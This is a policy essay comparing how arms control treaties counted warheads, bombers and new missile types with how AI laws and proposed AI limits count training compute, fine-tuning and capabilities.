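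START counted cruise missiles on bombers toward its ceiling on warheads, but it counted fewer than the bombers could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to twenty. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight, although it could carry up to sixteen. A nuclear bomber not equipped for these missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry sixteen or more bombs and short-range missiles.

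The United States had pressed for the discount because, Pifer explains, bombers are slower than missiles, can be recalled after take-off, and have to get past air defences, which no treaty limited. They are therefore poorly suited to a surprise attack, the danger that most worried both governments. Because the negotiators counted bombers at less than their capacity, a weapon on an aircraft used up less of the treaty limit than one on a missile.

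The Soviet negotiators worried about how many weapons the discount would hide, and the thresholds of 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers were a compromise. Above them, each additional bomber counted as the full number of cruise missiles for which its type and variant was equipped. The 151st American bomber might count as twenty warheads when the 150th had counted as ten. This limited the United States to 1,500 uncounted cruise missiles on its bombers (150 times ten) and the Soviet Union to 1,440 (180 times eight). The commentary calls these numbers roughly comparable, which helps explain why both sides could accept a rule they knew was inaccurate.

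The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no rule for counting bomber weapons, and the United States and Russia each used their own. The United States counted weapons stored at its bomber bases as well as any on the aircraft. Russia counted no bomber weapons, because none were on board. Moving a weapon from a bomber base to central storage therefore removed it from the American total. According to Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, the United States moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles this way over the five years before 2010, leaving at the bases only the weapons it meant to count.

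New START, which the two countries signed in April 2010, went back to a fixed number and set it at one.

| Agreement | Bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | Other nuclear bomber |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | Most missiles carried by any bomber of its type; national average no higher than 28 | Weapons not counted |
| START (1991) | Ten for the first 150 American, eight for the first 180 Soviet, then the full number equipped | One |
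| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Each government's own choice | Each government's own choice |
| New START (2010) | One | One |

### How far the START totals had drifted by 2009

START's numbers were a reasonable guide to the two arsenals when the negotiators agreed on them. The totals Pifer reports show that this was no longer true by the treaty's last data exchange, in July 2009.

| July 2009 | Warheads attributed under START | Warheads deployed |
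|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 5,900 | About 2,200 |
| Russia | Almost 3,900 | 2,600 to 2,700 (most analysts' estimate) |

The START count for the United States was more than two and a half times the number of warheads it had deployed, while Russia's was about one and a half times its deployed number. As a result, the United States had about 50 percent more warheads than Russia under START's rules, even though it had fewer deployed.

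Missiles account for most of the excess in the American count. *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the official tally for January 2009, attributes 4,514 warheads to American missiles alone, about twice as many as the United States had deployed on missiles and bombers together. The United States had removed far more warheads from its missiles than the downloading rules let it subtract from the count. The 50 Peacekeeper silos that the air force had emptied by 2005 but not destroyed could add 500 warheads to the count, at ten per empty silo.

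Some of the excess reflected a real capacity to add warheads. A submarine missile that counts as eight but carries four can carry eight again if its owner has kept the other four in storage, and a rival planning for the worst would want to know that. A rival could learn much less from the count for the empty Peacekeeper silos, which had no missiles to load. The START total combined both cases, so nobody could tell from it how many warheads the United States had ready or how many it could quickly add.

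### Counting the load on each missile

The New START negotiators replaced attribution for missiles with a count of the warheads actually loaded on each one, and set a limit of 1,550 warheads. The count for each missile could change during the life of the treaty. This particularly suited the United States, because its navy loaded different numbers of warheads on its Tridents and planned to keep doing so.

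Re-entry vehicles with conventional explosives also counted, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart from nuclear ones. Decoys and ballast did not count. If inspectors doubted that an object was non-nuclear, they could check it with radiation detectors, according to the American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

Satellites cannot see how many re-entry vehicles are under a missile's nose cone, so the count began with each country's own declaration, updated every six months. Inspectors then checked it by sampling. Each country could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. The hosts first gave the inspectors a list of the number of warheads on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts had to let them check that its load matched the list. This order made the hosts commit to a number for every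 missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick.

A small sample can deter large-scale cheating but will often miss a few extra warheads. Suppose a country secretly puts one extra warhead on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors choose ten missiles a year at random. Each choice has a 90 percent chance of missing the extra warheads, so the chance that all ten miss is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Inspectors therefore have about a 65 percent chance of detecting the cheating within a year. If only one missile in a hundred has an extra warhead, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

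This was good enough for the purpose Pifer describes, detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. In a force of 400 missiles, one extra warhead on every tenth missile adds only 40 warheads, less than 3 percent of the limit. To gain a real advantage, a country would have to cheat on many more missiles and run a much higher risk of discovery.

The new rule brought the totals much closer to the real arsenals. In March 2012 the United States declared 1,737 warheads and Russia declared 1,492, according to *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012). The American count had fallen by more than 4,000 in under three years. Most of that drop came from the change of rule, since the United States had only about 2,200 deployed warheads at the start.

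Counting only the warheads on missiles leaves out those that could be added later. Pifer expected the United States to reach the New START limit of 1,550 mainly by removing warheads from missiles and to store many of them, at least at first. He estimated that it could return to perhaps more than 3,000 deployed warheads within months if Russia cheated. According to Kristensen, Russia had no such reserve because its missiles already carried close to their full load. Two countries with the same number of deployed warheads under New START could therefore have very different numbers a few months after the treaty broke down.

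The negotiators dealt with part of this problem by keeping a ceiling on launchers. Each country could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers in all, including empty launchers. An empty silo had counted as holding warheads under START. It no longer did, but it still counted toward the limit of 800. This limited how many launchers a country could fill with extra missiles, but not how many extra warheads it could put on missiles already in their launchers.

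### The dispute over one warhead per bomber

Bombers carried no weapons from day to day, so every bomber would have counted as zero under the actual-load rule. The American commentary gives this as the reason for using a fixed number. It justifies a low number with the older argument that bombers are not fast, first-strike weapons and so make a crisis less dangerous.

Neither reason explains why each bomber counted as one warhead. Inspectors could not simply count the weapons on bombers because there were none on board, but that would be equally true if each bomber counted as twelve. Bombers are slow, which is a reason to discount them somewhat, but START's negotiators had recognised this too and still counted many bombers as eight or ten. Kristensen asked why the new treaty's negotiators had not chosen ten again, or twelve, which he gave as the medium load of American and Russian bombers.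 When a reporter asked Ellen Tauscher, the American under secretary for arms control, to explain the rule, she replied that she would rather talk about why the treaty was important.

Kristensen called counting each bomber as one warhead a "fake" counting rule. It left roughly 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted, together more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined. At Engels, a Russian base near Saratov, 36 bombers would count as 36 warheads, although the bunkers might hold hundreds of weapons.

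Others made similar calculations and drew milder conclusions. Ford (2010), in *The "New START" Agreement*, worked out that the 60 American nuclear bombers, which counted as 60 warheads, could carry 1,136. If every American missile carried a single warhead, the country could deploy 1,922 warheads, which would count as 846 under the treaty's rules. Ford objected to the White House's claim that the treaty cut arsenals by a third, but did not think the bombers themselves were much of a danger.

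The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) defended counting one warhead per bomber as a compromise after Russia refused to have its bomber weapons counted. It argued that whether one was too low depended on what "deployed" meant. If only weapons on board count, one is too high, because the bombers carry none. The Center also pointed out that satellites could still count Russian bombers, and that American analysts had learned from fifteen years of START what those bombers could carry. It concluded that the United States was much better off with this rule than with no treaty.

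That conclusion is probably right, but Kristensen would not have disputed it. He wanted both countries to ratify the treaty quickly and valued it mainly for its inspections. He objected that the number 1,550 was misleading about how far the arsenals would shrink, and the Center's argument about definitions does not address that objection. A reader told that a country has 1,550 warheads will not guess that several hundred more may be in bunkers beside its bombers.

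The discount also affected missiles, and this effect is harder to defend. START permitted 6,000 warheads but no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles, so at least 1,100 had to be on bombers or go unused. New START had no separate limit on missile warheads, so a discount meant to favour slow bomber weapons allowed more warheads on fast missiles. With 60 bombers that counted as one warhead each, the United States could have 1,490 missile warheads. If the bombers had counted as twelve each, it could have had only 830.

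If each bomber had counted as twelve warheads, the negotiators might have agreed on a higher limit, since they chose the limit and the counting rule together. To keep the same 60 bombers and 1,490 missile warheads, the United States would have needed a limit of 2,210, almost the same as the Moscow Treaty's 2,200.

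## When did a changed weapon count as a different type?

Under SALT II and START, how a missile was counted depended on its type. Engineers keep changing missiles after they enter service, so the negotiators had to agree on when a changed missile became a different type. Otherwise a government could have changed how its missiles were counted by choosing what to call them.

### Five percent

SALT II let each country test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. Every other ICBM had to belong to a type that had already flown by 1 May 1979. Under the treaty text that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, a missile was new if it had a different number of stages from those earlier missiles, or if any stage used solid propellant instead of liquid or the reverse. It was also new if any one of its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from theirs by more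 than five percent.

The fixed date prevented small changes from adding up to a large one. If each version only had to resemble the one before it, engineers could have lengthened a missile by four percent at a time. After six steps it would have been more than a quarter longer without ever counting as a new type.

A missile could become lighter and still count as the same type if its owner had loaded fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys. Without this exception, removing warheads could have turned a permitted missile into a prohibited one. Accuracy and explosive power were not on the list, so a country could give an old missile much better guidance without making it a new type.

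The one permitted new type needed a different rule, because its design would still be changing during flight tests. The parties fixed the number of stages and the kind of propellant at the first launch. They fixed the dimensions and weights at the twenty-fifth launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, so that engineers could correct their mistakes. Without a cutoff, one permitted type could have grown into several.

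After that launch, the missile could not differ by more than five percent from the values it had then. A missile that weighed 80 tonnes at its twenty-fifth launch had to stay between 76 and 84 tonnes. The missiles flown in the last twelve of those launches also had to be within ten percent of one another, so a country could not fly very different missiles and choose among them afterwards. The same launch set the maximum number of re-entry vehicles. Each country had to tell the other when the first launch and the deciding launch took place.

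### Why START made it harder to be new

START used a similar list of features but mostly required larger changes. The START figures in the table come from the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*.

| Feature | Change that made a missile new under SALT II | Change that made a missile new under START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Kind of propellant | Any | Any |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
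| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, in the first stage or in the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, in the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if first-stage length also changed by 5% or more |

The thresholds differ because the two treaties gave governments opposite incentives. SALT II mostly prohibited new types of missile, so a low threshold caught more of the missiles the treaty was meant to stop. Under START, having a missile count as a new type could be an advantage. A country could never raise the number of warheads counted for an existing type, but a new type received its own number. A government that wanted to put several warheads on a single-warhead missile therefore had a reason to call it new, and a high threshold made that harder. Pifer says the rule was meant to ensure that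 a country had to build a new missile if it wanted to add warheads in this way.

The American government's commentary, in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that the negotiators wanted a missile to count as new only if it had required significant effort, including engineering work and flight tests. They measured the first stage by its solid-fuel motor or liquid-fuel tanks, so a longer outer casing would not make a missile count as new. If a country claimed its missile was new because of its launch-weight, the other side could weigh both the old and new missiles.

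To count as a new type, a missile had to differ from every type already declared, but the difference did not have to be the same each time. For example, it could have more stages than one declared type and a different propellant from another. Moving a missile from a silo to a submarine did not make it a new type. The whole existing type would then have counted as both land-based and submarine-based, and its old warhead number would still have applied.

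### How an aircraft could leave its type

Air forces often turn old bombers into tankers or reconnaissance aircraft. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these features with satellites and its other national technical means. An aircraft with no bomb bay might qualify, but a painted stripe would not be enough because the aircraft could still drop bombs.

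The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, known in the West as Bisons, as tankers. The treaty listed this type as a heavy bomber, and the Soviets promised to give the tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force. The negotiators simply agreed that another aircraft, the anti-submarine Tupolev-142, was not a heavy bomber, and that this set no precedent.

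For some distinctions, a visible difference was enough. Heavy bombers of an existing type that did not carry long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that did. The U.S. Air Force gave its B-52Gs that carried these missiles a curved fairing where the wing met the body, which satellites could see but had nothing to do with launching a missile. The weaker test carried less risk here because a B-52 without cruise missiles still counted toward the overall limit, while a tanker that passed the stricter test did not count at all.

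When START required items to be distinguishable, they had to differ both functionally and externally. According to the commentary that FAS reproduces, the items always needed a functional difference, because that is what makes one item truly different from another. If that difference wasn't visible from outside, the owner had to add an external one. The owner chose the features, which had to be visible to inspectors but not necessarily to satellites.

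START also restricted which bombers could be removed from the nuclear count. A country could convert a bomber to carry only non-nuclear weapons if that type of bomber had first been based at an air base more than ten years earlier. The Soviets had feared that the United States would exempt its advanced new bombers, such as the B-2, from the limits by declaring them non-nuclear.

### Clauses for weapons nobody had built

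Negotiators could not use measurements of existing missiles and aircraft to decide how to count a weapon that worked in a new way. They settled some of these cases in advance and left others to a permanent commission of representatives from the two governments. For SALT II, this was the Standing Consultative Commission, which had been created under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. START had its own Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission.

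| Future technology | What the parties settled in advance | What they left to a commission |
|---|---|---|
| MIRVs released by "other devices" (SALT II) | They count as MIRVs | Nothing |
| Bombers with a similar or superior mission (SALT II) | They count as heavy bombers | How to judge "similar or superior" |
| Very large undeclared bombers (START) | They count as heavy bombers unless the owner shows otherwise | Examining the owner's evidence |
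| Front sections of a "fundamentally new" design (START) | An interim warhead count, and at most two such missile types per country | Whether the 40 percent rule applies |
| New kinds of strategic arms (START) | Comparable nuclear arms are covered | Whether a disputed weapon is one of them |
| Missile defences using other physical principles (ABM Treaty) | No deployment without agreement | The specific limits |

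The MIRV clause didn't need a commission because it defined the technology by its result. If a missile sent re-entry vehicles to separate targets along unrelated paths, the vehicles counted as independently targetable, regardless of what device released them. The other side could watch for that result in flight tests.

"Similar or superior" was much harder to apply to a bomber. START replaced it with criteria that left less to negotiate. A bomber was heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kilograms of weapons, or if its owner had equipped it for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. An undeclared bomber type also counted as heavy if it covered more than 310 square metres when seen from above, unless its owner satisfied the other side that it met neither of those criteria.

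When the parties sent a question to a commission, what each could do during the talks mattered a great deal. START's interim warhead count for new front sections protected the owner from an indefinite delay. If one party developed an entirely new kind of weapon, either party could raise the matter, but the owner had no obligation to delay deployment, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The two governments signed the treaty without agreeing on whether a future non-nuclear weapon could fall under it. The Americans held that it could not, and the Soviets disagreed.

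The missile-defence clause, Agreed Statement D, favoured the party that objected. If someone invented a defence based on "other physical principles", such as a laser in place of an interceptor missile, neither government could deploy it until the two had discussed specific limits in the commission and adopted them by amending the treaty. The clause did not mention development or testing, and thirteen years later this omission caused the most serious of the disputes over future technology.

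### Lasers and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty barred each country from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. It defined a missile-defence system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. In 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on lasers in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such devices.

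Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition covered only the three components that existed in 1972, so the ban on space-based systems did not apply to lasers. He read Agreed Statement D as the only provision that did, and it restricted only deployment. If the treaty had already covered future devices, he argued, the negotiators would not have needed the statement. He also found no clear evidence in the negotiating record that the Soviets had accepted a wider ban.

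Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, disagreed. He and other defenders of the traditional reading argued that the word "currently" made the three components examples, and that the definition covered anything that did the same job. The statement was still necessary because the treaty permitted a few defences at fixed sites on land, where a country could otherwise have deployed lasers. Senator Sam Nunn examined the classified negotiating record and also rejected the new reading in 1987. The Soviet government held to the traditional one.

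The traditional reading is more convincing because it gives both "currently" and the statement a function. Sofaer's reading would also, oddly, ban testing an ordinary interceptor in space but allow testing a laser there for the same purpose.

The commission did not settle the matter. The Reagan administration said its new reading was justified but that it would keep its programme within the traditional one, and Congress used its control of spending to hold the administration to that commitment. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

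### The SS-25: old or new?

The Soviet Union declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its one new type under SALT II. In February 1983 it began flight-testing another missile, the single-warhead SS-25, which Russians call the Topol. Soviet officials described it as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. Their designations, RS-12 for the SS-13 and RS-12M for the SS-25, were consistent with that description.

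Reagan reported to Congress in January 1984 that the SS-25 was a probable violation of SALT II, and by the end of 1985 his administration had dropped the word "probable". The administration calculated that the missile's throw-weight was more than five percent greater than the SS-13's. In the 1984 report, Reagan added that the SS-25 would break another rule even if it were an old type. SALT II required the single warhead on such a missile to make up at least half of its throw-weight, so that there would be little room for more warheads, and in the one test with usable data the warhead made up less than half.

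The Soviets replied that the Americans had underestimated the older missile's throw-weight. This was hard to disprove at the time because SALT II listed the number of launchers on each side but gave no agreed weights or dimensions for the missiles. American analysts had to work out the SS-13's throw-weight from old flight tests, and Soviet engineers encrypted much of the data that the SS-25 transmitted in flight. The five percent test was of limited use because the two sides disagreed by more than that about the SS-13's throw-weight.

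Evidence from START supports the American claim. In 1991 the two governments listed the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate types, with throw-weights of 600 and 1,000 kilograms. START and SALT II defined throw-weight slightly differently, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of two-thirds.

### The RS-24: a new missile or a new front end?

Russia later had the opposite interest in the same family of missiles. It had developed the Topol into the Topol-M, which also carried one warhead, and an American statement published by the Defense Department lists the Topol-M as a variant of the SS-25. In May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which carried several warheads and appeared to be a Topol-M with a new front section. START prohibited the extra warheads if the missile was a Topol-M, but Russia called it the prototype of a new type.

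Russia's declarations under START show how close the Topol-M had already come to being new.

| Measurement | Topol | Topol-M | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-weight | 45.1 tonnes | 47.2 tonnes | +5% |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3% |
| First-stage length, as measured for this test | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −7% |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% |

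The Topol-M's first stage had changed by more than five percent, so a throw-weight increase of 21 percent would have made the missile a new type. The actual increase was slightly smaller. Under SALT II, that increase would still have made the missile a new type, because it was several times the five percent limit.

Whether the RS-24 counted as a new type depended on which missile it was compared with. Compared with the Topol, it needed a throw-weight of only 1,210 kilograms, ten more than the Topol-M's. Compared with the Topol-M, it needed at least 1,452 kilograms and a different first stage, and it apparently had the same one. The definition required a comparison with each type "declared previously". Russia had declared the Topol-M a variant of the Topol rather than a new type, which favoured comparing the RS-24 with the Topol. But under that reading, a country could make one large change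 in two steps, with the first too small to count as a new type and the second measured from the original missile.

Russia may not have needed to win that dispute, because START was due to expire in December 2009 and Russia could wait until then without declaring the figures that would have settled the argument. Under the treaty, a prototype missile had no warhead number or throw-weight until its owner had flight-tested more than twenty or deployed a launcher. Russia began deploying the disputed missile in 2010.

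Senator Jon Kyl, quoted in the conservative magazine The New American, argued that Russia had cheated on the spirit of START, if not its letter. That description is fair, because Russia's position was legally defensible but resulted in several warheads on what had been a single-warhead missile, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

### What the commissions could settle

Each commission could act only if both governments agreed, so it worked best on practical questions. In 1974, for example, the Standing Consultative Commission produced detailed procedures for dismantling old launchers. It also discussed the SS-25, but had no power to choose between the two governments' figures.

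The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission took up the RS-24 in December 2007. The Defense Department's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007) records what the two sides agreed. Russia had converted a Topol-M test launcher for the new missile by replacing cables and boxes of equipment. It promised to mark the launcher with paint or something similar, and to ship the missiles in canisters with a removable red section at the front and a four-digit number on the side. The United States accepted these arrangements, which let inspectors tell the missiles apart but did not settle whether the RS-24 met the definition of a new type.

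The commission could also agree on a practice while leaving the law in dispute. At an earlier session, the Americans agreed to measure one launch canister a year for each variant of the SS-25, "without prejudice to the U.S. legal position" on what the treaty entitled them to measure. Inspections could then continue without either side conceding the legal point.

In 2010 the State Department reported that Russia had kept within START's central limits for all fifteen years, but that some issues before the commission were still unresolved when the treaty expired. Rose Gottemoeller, the American official responsible for verification, described the remaining issues as minor technical matters (Collina and Crail 2010, *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*). She gave this view while her administration was asking the Senate to approve New START. Russia published its own list of complaints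 the next month.

Two of the Russian complaints concerned weapons that the United States said it had moved out of the nuclear count. Russia argued that the United States had not shown that its conversion of B-1 bombers to conventional missions was irreversible. It also objected that the United States had turned five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California into launchers for missile-defence interceptors. The commission never resolved the objection about the silos, but the next treaty, New START, prohibits any more conversions of that kind. According to Collina and Crail, American officials have said that addressing the Russian concerns was one of the main reasons for the ban.

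## What do AI laws and proposed AI limits count?

Most AI rules that contain a number count training compute. They differ on how much compute brings a model under the rule, which stages of development count toward the total, and how to treat a model when two companies each did part of the work. Proposals to slow or stop AI development need rules on the same points, and some count capabilities instead of compute.

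### The numbers in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had begun to use 10^26 in their own bills.

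The European Union sets two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model also poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. START had a similar presumption for very large bombers.

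The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons for a change. In September 2026, Ansari still gave 10^25 as the threshold in force.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

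New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold for operations, but also required the computing to be worth more than $100 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including by adding the revenue test.

### What goes into the total

The European count is cumulative. According to the AI Act's preamble, it covers computation meant to improve the model before release, including the first long stage of training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model. If only the first stage counted, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving computation into later stages.

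The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give developers two ways to estimate the total. One, the hardware-based method, multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached and the time they ran. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

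The architecture-based method estimates the number of training operations from the model's design. Training the most common kind of language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which is a short piece of text. A model with 400 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The other method relies on the data centre's records, so an official can use each method to check the other.

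Synthetic data is harder to count fairly. Suppose a developer uses that 400-billion-weight model to write a trillion tokens of training data for a smaller model. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the trillion tokens take 8 × 10^23 operations. That is about 2 percent of the operations used to train the larger model, although the smaller one may gain much of the larger model's ability. The preamble counts the operations used to generate the data but does not mention those used to train the model that generated it.

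The version of the bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The new model's own training compute did not matter. This attribution by descent resembles the type rule in SALT II. The exemption for cheap distillation spared small developers, but it would also have exempted a strong model distilled for $4 million.

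### When one company changes another's model

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a model that another company has trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of a new model if the change is significant, but its legal duties as provider cover only the modification. The Commission judges significance case by case, but it generally presumes a change is significant if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission describes this threshold as high and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it, according to its *General FAQ*.

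The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. However much that developer adds later, the result still counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). This is sensible for a threshold, because the duties stay attached to the model and the developer cannot escape them by renaming an updated version. It would be dangerous in a ban on new models, because a developer could keep improving an old one without limit. SALT II and START defined a new missile differently for a similar reason.

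A hypothetical case shows how the laws divide responsibility. Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and Company B fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

In the European Union, A's model is well above the 10^25 threshold, so A has the duties that come with systemic risk. B used less than a third of A's compute (3 × 10^25), so B is presumably not a provider. Yet B used twice the compute that would have brought a model trained from scratch under the systemic-risk rules.

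The result changes if A keeps its figure secret. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. B used six times as much, so it would now count as a provider. This fallback prevents B from avoiding the rule by claiming not to know A's figure, but it also means that B's status can depend on A's decision to keep the figure secret. START counted doubt about a weapon against its owner, who, unlike B, could resolve it.

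California's law calculates a frontier model's compute by adding the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. If A had done the fine-tuning itself, its total of 1.1 × 10^26 would clearly have made it a frontier developer.

If company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, it is unclear whether either is a frontier developer. The fine-tuned model's total is above 10^26, so it seems to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train one. Read literally, neither company qualifies. A court could instead count A's compute toward B's total, since the definition includes the original run. B would then have a frontier developer's duties even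 though it used less than a fifth of the compute.

The revoked federal order referred to the computing power used to train a model but did not specify whether a second company had to include the first company's share.

Europe's one-third rule can also miss large changes when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30 percent of the original compute, the last version has used 90 percent more training compute than the original, but no single company has passed the one-third threshold. The Commission could still find that one of them made a significant change, because the fraction is only an indicator. A treaty limit would need a firmer rule, such as adding up all the training compute used since a fixed date.

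### Caps on new training and on changes to old models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These thresholds are only examples. The European Union now presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the ban would begin.

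Many existing models already exceed the ceiling, and the drafters want people to keep using them, so these models are instead subject to a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. The parties would count the whole training run for a new model, but only the added post-training compute for an existing one.

The cap on additions is far stricter than the European one-third rule. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 300 times what the treaty would allow. A modifier in Europe can also add more compute to a larger model without becoming a provider, while the treaty's cap is the same for every old model. A fixed cap makes sense for a limit, because the strongest old models are the most likely to become dangerous with further training.

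A cap of this kind works only if the parties count the total compute across successive rounds of training. Otherwise a developer could run ten rounds of 10^23 FLOP and add 10^24 in total. Inspectors would need a record of each old model as it stood when the treaty took effect, so that nobody could pass off a later model as an old one. Because old models are exempt from the ceiling on new training, developers would have a reason to finish the largest models they could before that date.

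Besides limiting compute, the proposal would restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would confirm that monitored runs used only approved methods. Its drafters believe it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but expect advances in AI capabilities or development methods to weaken it.

### Counting by what a system can do

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

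*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by capability and doesn't specify an amount of compute. It covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that lacks the first capability now still meets that definition if it "can easily be modified" to show it.

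That phrase counts potential, as START's 40 percent rule did for new missiles, but it includes no formula for deciding what "easily" means. A change that takes an expert team a week may be impossible for most users, and a model that is hard to modify today may become easy to modify once somebody publishes a better method. The sponsors' summary also leaves open which systems are advanced enough for the pause to cover.

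The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of what it calls precursor characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Two of the six are the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

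Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw AI that leading laboratories already have. The best evidence is that the sponsors themselves, in a press release, described current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but a system that automates research would have the trait regardless of how fast it works.

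Reason's reading is persuasive. The sponsors also propose a pause, so they may well want to stop current models. But in that case the list does little to separate superintelligence from the systems that come before it. A type rule has to sort items into groups, and this one may put every leading model in the same group.

When a law defines the prohibited item by capability, a developer may also learn that a model is prohibited only by testing it after building it. Training compute, by contrast, can be calculated in advance. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could face prosecution for misjudging how a training run would turn out. That risk may encourage caution, but a capability definition doesn't give careful developers a numerical limit to stay below.

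### A waiting period for stronger models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes delaying the use of a new model instead of capping its size. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build better ones still. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent this process from running without human involvement. Amodei treats self-improvement as a matter of degree because developers already use AI for small parts of their research, while the Sanders and Casar bill treats the capacity for it as something a system either has or lacks.

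*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a speed limit in the form of a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time, developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The passage gives no measure of "significantly greater" and does not specify which earlier model to compare against.

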